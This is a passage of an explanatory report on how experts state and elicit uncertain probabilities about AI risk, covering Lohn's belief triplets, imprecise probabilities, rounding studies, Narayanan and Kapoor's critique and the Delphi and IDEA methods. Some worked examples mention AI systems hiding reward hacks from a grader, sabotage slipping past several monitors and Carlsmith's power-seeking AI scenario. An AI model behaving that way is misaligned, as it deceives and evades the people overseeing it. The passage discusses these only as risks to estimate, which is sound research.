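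In Lohn's other example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives you an 80% Belief that Mustard is guilty, but not a 20% Belief that he is innocent. An unreliable witness may still accuse the right person, so the remaining 20% is ignorance.

Experts on AI risk could express the same idea with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The Belief in catastrophe is C and its Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two experts who both give a probability of 25% could have very different triplets:

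| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks that catastrophe is fairly unlikely and that they know everything relevant. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence for or against it. Lohn argues that policymakers should treat these as different claims.

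The triplets could also show where people disagree. Lohn cites a group of sceptics who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a concerned group who put it at 25%. Both could have a Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn admits that the groups' arguments suggest they also disagree about the case for catastrophe. The concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

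Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against. Experts could answer these questions without learning new mathematics, but their numbers may be no easier to trust than probabilities. Lohn acknowledges that experts have had more practice with probabilities and that Belief is also an attempt to "quantify the unknowable".

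### The case for a single probability

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, object to these extra quantities because a developer has to either release a model or hold it back, and comparing the expected results requires a probability. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote on climate policy, advises people without firm probabilities to estimate them as well as they can and still choose the option with the highest expected value. On this view, the veteran and the newcomer should make the same decision about the next model if they can't run a trial first.

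A Bayesian doesn't have to ignore what they don't know. For the die, they can give each unseen side an independent 1/3 chance of having a star:

| Stars on the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |

The average is two stars, so the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The distribution also contains Lohn's other answers, 1/6 for one star and 4/6 for four. Unlike a Plausibility of 4/6, it shows that four stars would be quite a coincidence. It also determines how the probability should change if you see another side. A Bayesian represents the weight of evidence by how the probability responds to new evidence, as with the veteran and the newcomer.

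The distribution depends on an assumption about the unseen sides. If each has a 1/2 chance of being a star, the probability of rolling a star is 5/12, or 42%. Lohn's formula also depends on an assumption, but an unstated one. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it assumes that the 99.6% the expert doesn't know would split between the two outcomes in the same 1:3 ratio as the 0.4% they do know. Splitting the unknown part evenly would give a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. The formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against catastrophe. For the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a probability of 100%, even though the expert has almost no evidence of any kind.

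Belief also lacks an agreed meaning in terms of bets. For the die, your Belief is 1/6 in a star and 2/6 in a blank. If these were fair prices, you would sell a £1 ticket on each for 50 pence in total and have to pay out £1 whatever happened. You could more safely treat Belief as the most you would pay for a ticket and Plausibility as the least you would sell it for. But this treats them as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, and Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when analysts combine conflicting evidence. Without a clear link to bets or probabilities, it is hard to say what would make a stated Belief wrong, and you can't apply the Brier score to it directly.

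### Ranges of probability

Another response to ignorance is to keep probabilities but allow more than one. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's beliefs are like those of a committee in which each member has an exact probability. For a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, all the members say 50%. For a coin nobody has tossed, they might say anything from 0% to 100%. For the die, their probabilities of a star range from 1/6 to 4/6, so you would pay up to 17 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the die lands on a star, and sell one for 67 pence or more. Between those prices, you could refuse both to buy and to sell, which a strict Bayesian can't do.

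Supporters of probability ranges point to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second that red is less likely. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range from 0 to 2/3 does if people are cautious about bets whose odds they don't know.

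Many decision theorists think this caution is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, and that some experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests. But a regulator deciding whether to permit a model may have good reason to be cautious, because the people who would suffer from a wrong decision haven't agreed to the bet.

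The harder problem is how to choose when the committee disagrees. One rule is to pick the option whose worst expected result is best, but this can let a single extreme opinion determine the choice. Bradley and colleagues prefer a rule by Brian Hill, a co-author, in which the range of probabilities depends on the stakes. The decision maker uses the best-estimate range for a minor decision and, for a major one, a wider range that they are more confident contains the right probability. This rule suits the IPCC's reports, which rank findings by confidence without measuring how much more confidence one deserves than another.

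Researchers disagree about whether the IPCC should adopt such a model. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that IPCC authors couldn't apply one coherently and that the results could mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) replies that the model is meant to make findings more consistent and confidence levels more useful for decisions.

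Wide ranges can also make learning impossible. If the newcomer's committee includes every possible opinion, some members will hold theirs so firmly that ten trials barely change them, and the range will still be 0–100% afterwards. The newcomer has to exclude some opinions to learn anything from the trials, and that takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a single distribution. The width of a range doesn't measure the amount of evidence either, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave the range as wide as it would be with no witnesses.

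### Choosing between two approaches

Suppose a funder can support one of two alignment approaches. One is a grader that researchers have tested on many models. The other is a verification scheme that nobody has tried. Experts give each a 30% chance of passing the same audit in 2030. Here is how the different formats might describe them, with invented numbers:

| Format | Grader | Verification scheme |
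| --- | --- | --- |
| Single probability | 30% | 30% |
| IPCC | Unlikely (high confidence) | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| ICD 203 | Unlikely. High confidence. | Unlikely. Low confidence. |
| Lohn's triplet | [0.27, 0.63, 0.10] | [0.03, 0.07, 0.90] |
| Plausibility | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Range of probabilities | 25–35% | 5–70% |
| Probability after a pilot study | 32% if it goes well, 28% if not | 60% if it goes well, 10% if not |

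The single probability makes the approaches look equally good. The next five rows show that much less is known about the verification scheme, but they don't show how the funder should respond. A funder who has to choose now and wants the best worst case would pick the grader, whose worst case is 25%, compared with 5% for the scheme. A funder impressed by the Plausibility of 0.93 might pick the scheme, although that number is high mainly because nobody has tested the scheme.

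The last row helps most if the funder can pay for a pilot first. Suppose a pilot of the scheme has a 40% chance of going well. If it does, the funder would back the scheme, which would then have a 60% chance of success. Otherwise the funder would back the grader, which has a 30% chance. The chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, compared with 30% without a pilot. A pilot of the grader, with even odds of going well, would raise the chance only to 31%.

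These figures are harder to give than a confidence level because the experts have to say what the pilot would measure and how much they would learn from it. Sometimes no affordable pilot would change the estimate. For example, if the audit concerned a superintelligence, the scheme's last entry might be 30% whether the pilot went well or badly. The evidence would still be weak, but the funder would have no reason to pay for the pilot.

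## How precise a stated probability should be

The experts in the last example gave both approaches a 30% chance. If they had said 31.46%, a funder would have wondered where the last two digits came from. False precision means stating a number more finely than the judgment behind it can support. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* describes someone who puts the chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 at exactly 45.11782%. That person "would sound like a loon", but a sceptic can ask why 45% is any better.

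Writers can also make the opposite mistake of stating a probability too vaguely. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and propose a test for telling the two mistakes apart. The test is to round a large number of forecasts whose outcomes are known and see whether their scores get worse. If they do, the extra digits contained information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, expected the extra digits to contain none. He warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist"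 and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each year the project named its top 2% "superforecasters", and most of them stayed ahead in later years.

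Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. This represents phrases like "we assess", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The researchers also tried seven equal bins and the seven bands of ICD 203. They compared each question's Brier score before and after rounding. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average, with the median in brackets.

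| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | ICD 203 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31% (22%) | 12% (7%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15% (10%) | 6% (4%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 49% (30%) | 18% (11%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562% (142%) | 236% (55%) | 40% (10%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

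The 562% figure is so high because superforecasters were often nearly certain and right. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two bins, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is more than 150 times worse. A few questions like this pull up the average, so the median is a better guide. Even by the median, coarse rounding worsened the best forecasters' scores far more than anyone else's.

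As the last column shows, rounding to the ICD 203 bands had a smaller effect, reducing most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1% and superforecasters' by a few per cent. But these figures assume that readers take a term such as "likely" to mean the midpoint of its official band, and the experiments on fixed vocabularies show that many don't. Misreading is therefore a stronger reason than lost precision to prefer numbers to a seven-term scale.

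Precision mattered most near the ends of the scale. When forecasts were rounded into seven equal bins, superforecasters' median loss was about 1% for forecasts near 50%, and 32% for forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%. Across all forecasters, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, presumably because many people had given probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

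Friedman and colleagues also estimated the number of bins beyond which finer detail made no detectable difference to the accuracy of each person's forecasts. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, which corresponds to steps of about 9 percentage points. From their regressions, they estimated three or four bins for a typical forecaster outside that group. This method probably understates people's ability, because small losses in accuracy are hard to detect without many forecasts. Still, the results give a superforecaster good reason to say 70% instead of "likely", but almost none to refine 70% to 73%.

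The ability to use finer steps was associated with practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability, but not with education or skill with numbers. The project had assigned the training and the teams at random. AI safety researchers could presumably learn to use finer steps too, at least on questions like those in the tournament.

Many questions in AI safety differ from those in the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied. The average forecast there came 76 days before its question closed. The results held for the tournament's shorter and longer horizons, but it had no questions about events decades away. Forecasters could also learn from how earlier questions turned out. Although Friedman and colleagues describe world politics as unusually hard to predict, elections, economic growth and weapons tests have histories that give forecasters rough base rates. They suggest that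 fields with firmer base rates, such as medicine, may also gain from precision. That reasoning doesn't extend to superintelligence, which has no track record. A forecast about next month's reward-hacking experiment is much more like the tournament forecasts, and steps of 5 or 10 percentage points seem reasonable for it.

### Rounding small probabilities by ratio

If a researcher believes a safeguard has a 73% chance of failing but says 70%, their expected Brier score rises by the square of the difference, 0.0009. Rounding to the nearest 10 points adds at most 0.0025. For decisions, though, the expected harm, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage, matters more.

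| Honest probability of failure | Stated probability | Added to expected Brier score | Effect on expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 70% | 0.0009 | 4% too low |
| 4% | 5% | 0.0001 | 25% too high |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | Ten times too high |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | Disappears |

The rounding in the last two rows of the table affects the Brier score least, but a developer who relies on the 1% could spend ten times too much on a precaution, and one who relies on the 0% would spend nothing.

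Researchers should therefore round small probabilities by ratio. For example, they could use a scale of 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000 and so on, and choose the value that differs from their estimate by the smallest factor. Rounding then changes the estimate by a factor of at most about 1.8. If a safeguard will almost certainly hold, they should round its chance of failure, because rounding "99.9% safe" to "99% safe" multiplies that chance by ten. Separately, the argument behind a tiny probability may itself contain a mistake, which limits how small a probability anyone can honestly state.

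### What numbers do to the people who give and read them

The tournament's forecasters all answered in numbers, so their results can't show whether people judge better in numbers or in words. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) randomly assigned national security officials and online respondents to answer in numbers or in words. The 35 questions included whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014.

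People who answered in numbers did worse than those who answered in words. Their Brier scores were 14% higher among officials and 11% higher among online participants, although the gap shrank to between 4% and 8% when the researchers translated the words into numbers in other ways. People who used numbers also expressed more certainty. Officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers, compared with 19 points when they used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half of each group showed no significant difference. Training may also help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

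Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that people were more cautious about acting when given a numerical probability than when given words. They were testing the common worry that readers will take a number for a scientific result and act on it too readily. Participants read stories about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and others that there was a 65% chance they were. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Online respondents were also less willing to act when given numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, the drop in support was small enough to be due to chance.

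The numbers themselves may not have made people more cautious, however. One version of the rescue story gave a 65% chance that the hostages were there and an 80% chance of getting them out alive if so, which makes 52% overall. The other version replaced these numbers with "likely" and "very likely". Kucharski's respondents typically read "likely" as 75% and the similar phrase "highly likely" as 90%, which would make about 68% overall. People who read the words may have thought the mission had better odds. If so, the experiment is another example of words misleading readers, but it still gives no evidence that numbers make people rash.

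Researchers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some people saw only a figure, some also saw a range, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Over four online experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had practically no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In a fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

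*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about the share of older Covid patients needing hospital care. In a British follow-up, a range around a forecast of next week's deaths didn't reduce trust either. So a researcher who is unsure should give a range instead of writing that "there is considerable uncertainty".

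These experiments concerned statistics, and none tested a range around the probability of a single event. Readers may also miss how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. A writer who gives a range of 5% to 70% should probably add that it is very wide and explain why.

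### The argument that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for policy

Rounding a probability doesn't help if the estimate itself is a guess. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about existential risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies, only to their use in government policy. They argue that a legitimate state must justify the burdens it imposes on people, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, without relying on controversial beliefs those people could reasonably reject. A forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't enough justification unless there is a good reason to believe it.

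Narayanan and Kapoor think a reason for a probability estimate could come from only three places, one of which is past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, but argue that extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past. The extinction of animal species, for instance, is not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

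Theory can also support a precise probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to do so. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists.

That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

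Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not be enough reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction and we can't tell from scores whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better.

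This part of the argument is overstated. The figure of a trillion questions applies when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 are enough, of which only the 800 or so about events below 1% make any difference. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the true chance were 1%, there would be only a 5% probability of none happening. But finding 300 suitable events would be hard, and the result might not carry over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious problem.

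Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so it is safer to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Errors also matter more when the stakes are this high. With billions of lives at risk, even 1% could seem to justify halting AI development, so a government that relies on a bad estimate could make a very serious mistake.

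### The probability inside a decision

The main reply is that a government acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. Friedman and colleagues make the general point that nobody can support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the costs. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

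Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government is applying a rule about the burden of proof, not relying on a hidden estimate of the risk. But few people would keep to that rule no matter how high the risk was. Anyone who would accept the restriction if the risk were 50% and reject it if the risk were 0.001% has a threshold in between, and has to judge which side of it the real risk is on.

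The essay's own recommendations also depend on such judgments. It describes restrictions on AI development as likely to increase existential risk, and recommends policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". "Likely" and "negligible" are verbal probability terms and have the usual problems of such terms. One commenter asked why good policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

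The reply doesn't make anyone's 10% trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number has no authority of its own and that forecasters should explain their process and evidence. They also show that numbers don't prevent all misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high for the label. But others can at least challenge a stated 15%, and the government in the example doesn't need an exact figure to decide on the restriction. It can decide if every defensible estimate is above 0.2%, or if every one is below it.

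### Ways to state a weak judgment

A range is precise enough to act on when both ends would lead to the same decision. For example, "between 1% and 10%" is enough to justify the restriction above. With "between 0.01% and 10%", the two ends would lead to different decisions, so a government would know that its choice depends on something the experts can't yet tell it.

For small risks, researchers can often support no more than an order of magnitude. They can say "nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100" without implying a more precise figure. If the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, they can describe the spread. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to present a distribution in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, arguing that "means are misleading" in such cases.

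The spread can mislead too if it replaces the average. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The middle of that range in orders of magnitude is 1%, but the overall probability is the average, 5.05%, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure. A developer who used "around 1%" to calculate the expected harm would underestimate it by a factor of five. The researcher should report both the range and the 5% average.

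Sometimes the ratio of two probabilities is easier to defend than either probability. A researcher may not know whether debate has a 5% or a 40% chance of passing an audit, but still think it about twice as likely to pass as an untested verification scheme. If the researcher overestimates both probabilities by the same factor, the ratio is still correct. The ratio may be all a funder needs to choose between two proposals of equal cost. It isn't enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an approach can be twice as likely to pass as its rival and still have a 90% chance of failing.

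## Drawing probabilities from experts, alone and in groups

If a developer emailed a researcher to ask for the probability that an alignment approach will work, the answer would reflect what the researcher knows, but also any numbers mentioned in the email and who else was going to read the reply. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. It is designed to capture what they know while reducing other influences on their answers.

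### Ranges that are too narrow

The ranges people give for uncertain quantities tend to be much too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. About 40% of the true values fell outside the ranges, rather than the 2% their stated confidence implied. After training with feedback, about 20% still did. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman later found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much people knew.

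People's estimates also shift toward numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. An email that mentions someone else's estimate of 10% could easily have the same effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts may also put too much weight on a recent, widely reported failure because it comes to mind easily.

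Anchoring may help to explain narrow ranges. Someone who starts from a best guess and moves outwards may stop too soon. The four-step question therefore asks for the ends first:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question on epidemiologists and ecologists. In the usual format, experts give a range for a set confidence level, such as 80%, while in the four-step question they choose a range and then say how sure they are of it. The researchers converted the four-step answers to 80% ranges, which contained the truth 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in most earlier studies.

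Suppose an expert estimates the share of planted sabotage attempts that the judges of AI debates will catch. The expert's best guess is 80%, with a range of 60% to 90%, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. To convert it to a range with 80% confidence, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 20 points to about 27, and the upper from 10 to about 13, which gives a range of 53–93%.

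SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, uses the four-step question in its risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also describe a check for anchoring in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and backed with false reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer isn't enough to show that experts generally resist anchors, but any organiser could repeat the check with little effort.

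The four-step question works better for measurable quantities, such as the share of sabotage attempts caught, than for one-off events. An approach will either pass its 2030 audit or fail it, so the result can't fall inside or outside a range of "20% to 50%". For such events, it is better to ask experts for a single probability, and then ask separately how far reasonable people could differ and what evidence would change the estimate.

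### Splitting a claim into steps

Some claims are too big to judge in one go. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith split the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People become able to build the relevant kind of AI system | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
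| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. A reader who thinks that is far too low can say which step is wrong, which they couldn't do if they had only the final number. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

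Murray and colleagues note that narrow steps are easier to estimate and show which evidence would matter most. However, they also note that experts may imagine different mechanisms for different steps, in which case the product of their estimates may not describe a coherent scenario. A list of steps also misses some routes to the outcome that an expert's overall judgment may have allowed for. For simplicity, SaferAI's own models give zero probability to any route to harm that isn't on the list, which biases them towards underestimating risk.

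Leaving out a step can also make an approach look more likely to work than it is. Suppose a researcher estimates an 80% chance that a new grader will catch reward hacks and, if it does, a 70% chance that training against it won't teach the model to hide them. Together, these give the approach a 56% chance of working. If there is then only a 60% chance that the developer will keep the grader on when it slows training, that chance falls to 34%.

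Treating steps as independent can distort an estimate even more. Suppose sabotage succeeds only if three monitors all miss it, and each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets through. But an attempt that gets past the first monitor is probably unusually good. If the second monitor misses half of those attempts, and the third misses 80% of the ones that get past both, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4% get through, 40 times as many. For a chain of things that all have to go right, assuming independence usually makes the estimate too pessimistic instead. Five requirements at 80% each give 33% if they are independent, but 52% if each success raises the chance of the next to 90%.

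*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models of AI risk assume that the quantities in them are independent, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the connections is laborious, because five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The easiest remedy is to ask for a conditional estimate, such as "How often does the third monitor miss an attempt that has fooled the other two?" If the expert answers this properly, the answer already accounts for the dependence.

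The way an organiser splits a claim can change the probability experts give it. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. A critic who lists ten ways for an approach to fail could raise the estimated risk in the same way. Splitting a disaster into a long chain of steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, because few people give any step a probability near 100%. So experts should also give an overall probability before they see the steps, and explain any gap between that and the probability the steps imply.

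### Answers shaded for an audience

Experts sometimes adjust their probabilities to suit their audience. In an online discussion of surveys about AI risk, one forecaster admitted unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities in two conversations with people who might have found high ones off-putting. The same forecaster had felt uneasy about entering 65% in a survey for claims that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but entered it anyway, on the understanding that the survey was anonymous.

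The pressure can also push estimates up. A researcher at an institute known for its pessimism about AI ran the survey and removed the respondents' names before publishing the answers. The researcher acknowledged that some respondents may have leaned towards the organiser's known views. The median answer to one of the two questions was 30%, compared with 10% in a similar survey run by other people. But the questions differed, and the survey with the higher median had more respondents from the pessimistic institute, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from this pressure.

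Experts therefore have to be anonymous to the organisers as well as to readers. But they can't build a track record if their names are never attached to their estimates. Someone outside the project could keep a list of who gave which estimate and use it only for scoring.

### Delphi, IDEA and the seismic levels

When several experts give their judgments in a meeting, the first speaker sets an anchor and junior people may hesitate to contradict senior ones. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of writing. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the process. Experts read the same briefing and each send in an estimate with their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the range of answers and the reasoning behind the outliers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue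 until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months. One assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) brings back discussion among the experts. They investigate the question and each make a private first estimate. They then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the results with a formula. The discussion is meant to clarify the question, share evidence and test the reasoning, and the experts don't have to agree.

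Nuclear engineers have a third system for estimating how strongly an earthquake could shake a power plant. In the 1980s two large studies reached very different results for the same American plants. A group called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reviewed them and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such work are procedural, not technical. It defined four levels of study:

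| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A small team reviews the published research and data |
| 2 | The team also contacts researchers who hold competing views |
| 3 | The team brings those researchers together in workshops, where they defend and challenge the views, and then weighs them |
| 4 | After similar workshops, each member of an expert panel makes a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines them |

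Reviewers check the work at every level, and at levels 3 and 4 they follow it from the start. The most useful idea for AI safety is to separate the roles of proponent and evaluator. A proponent argues for a particular theory, while an evaluator must represent the whole range of views that the evidence can support. A scientist may switch roles but must say which one they are in. In AI safety, the people who know most about an alignment approach are often its inventors, and they usually act as proponent and evaluator at once.

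Nobody can check the results of SSHAC studies by comparing them with what happens, because the earthquakes that matter most may strike a site less than once in ten thousand years. The case for the procedure is that outsiders can follow how the team reached its answer. Claims about superintelligence are similarly hard to check against outcomes.

### Whether discussion makes panels more accurate

There is better evidence for questions whose answers can be checked. In experiments on Delphi reviewed by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi panels were compared 16 times with the average answer from the same number of people who never saw one another's answers. The panels were more accurate in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi wasn't consistently better than other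 structured procedures, so perhaps using a structured procedure matters more than which one is used.

Talking face to face can also make a group's estimates more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had more than 5,000 people in a Buenos Aires auditorium answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. In the Good Judgment Project, teams also made better forecasts than people working alone.

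For each of these questions, someone in the room might have known the answer, or the organisers soon would. In a discussion, people with relevant knowledge can correct the others. When nobody has seen what they are discussing, a persuasive argument can lead a group to agree just as easily, but their agreement is no evidence that the argument is right.

### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

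Intelligence agencies train analysts in structured techniques meant to counter bias. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations and evidence, marks in a grid which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

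Agencies taught the technique for decades before anyone tested it much, and the results are disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without experience in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or to work however they liked on a problem with a known correct probability. The trained analysts didn't follow all its steps. They were somewhat better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

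Two arithmetic steps helped much more. The analysts' probabilities for mutually exclusive explanations often didn't add up to 100%. Adjusting them so that they did, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. AI safety surveys could use at least the first step, since the researchers who gave losing control of AI a higher probability than all AI catastrophes combined made the same kind of mistake.

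### SaferAI's two trials

SaferAI has tried the IDEA protocol on AI-enabled cybercrime. Its figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they are useful for testing the method but not for estimating the risk from current models.

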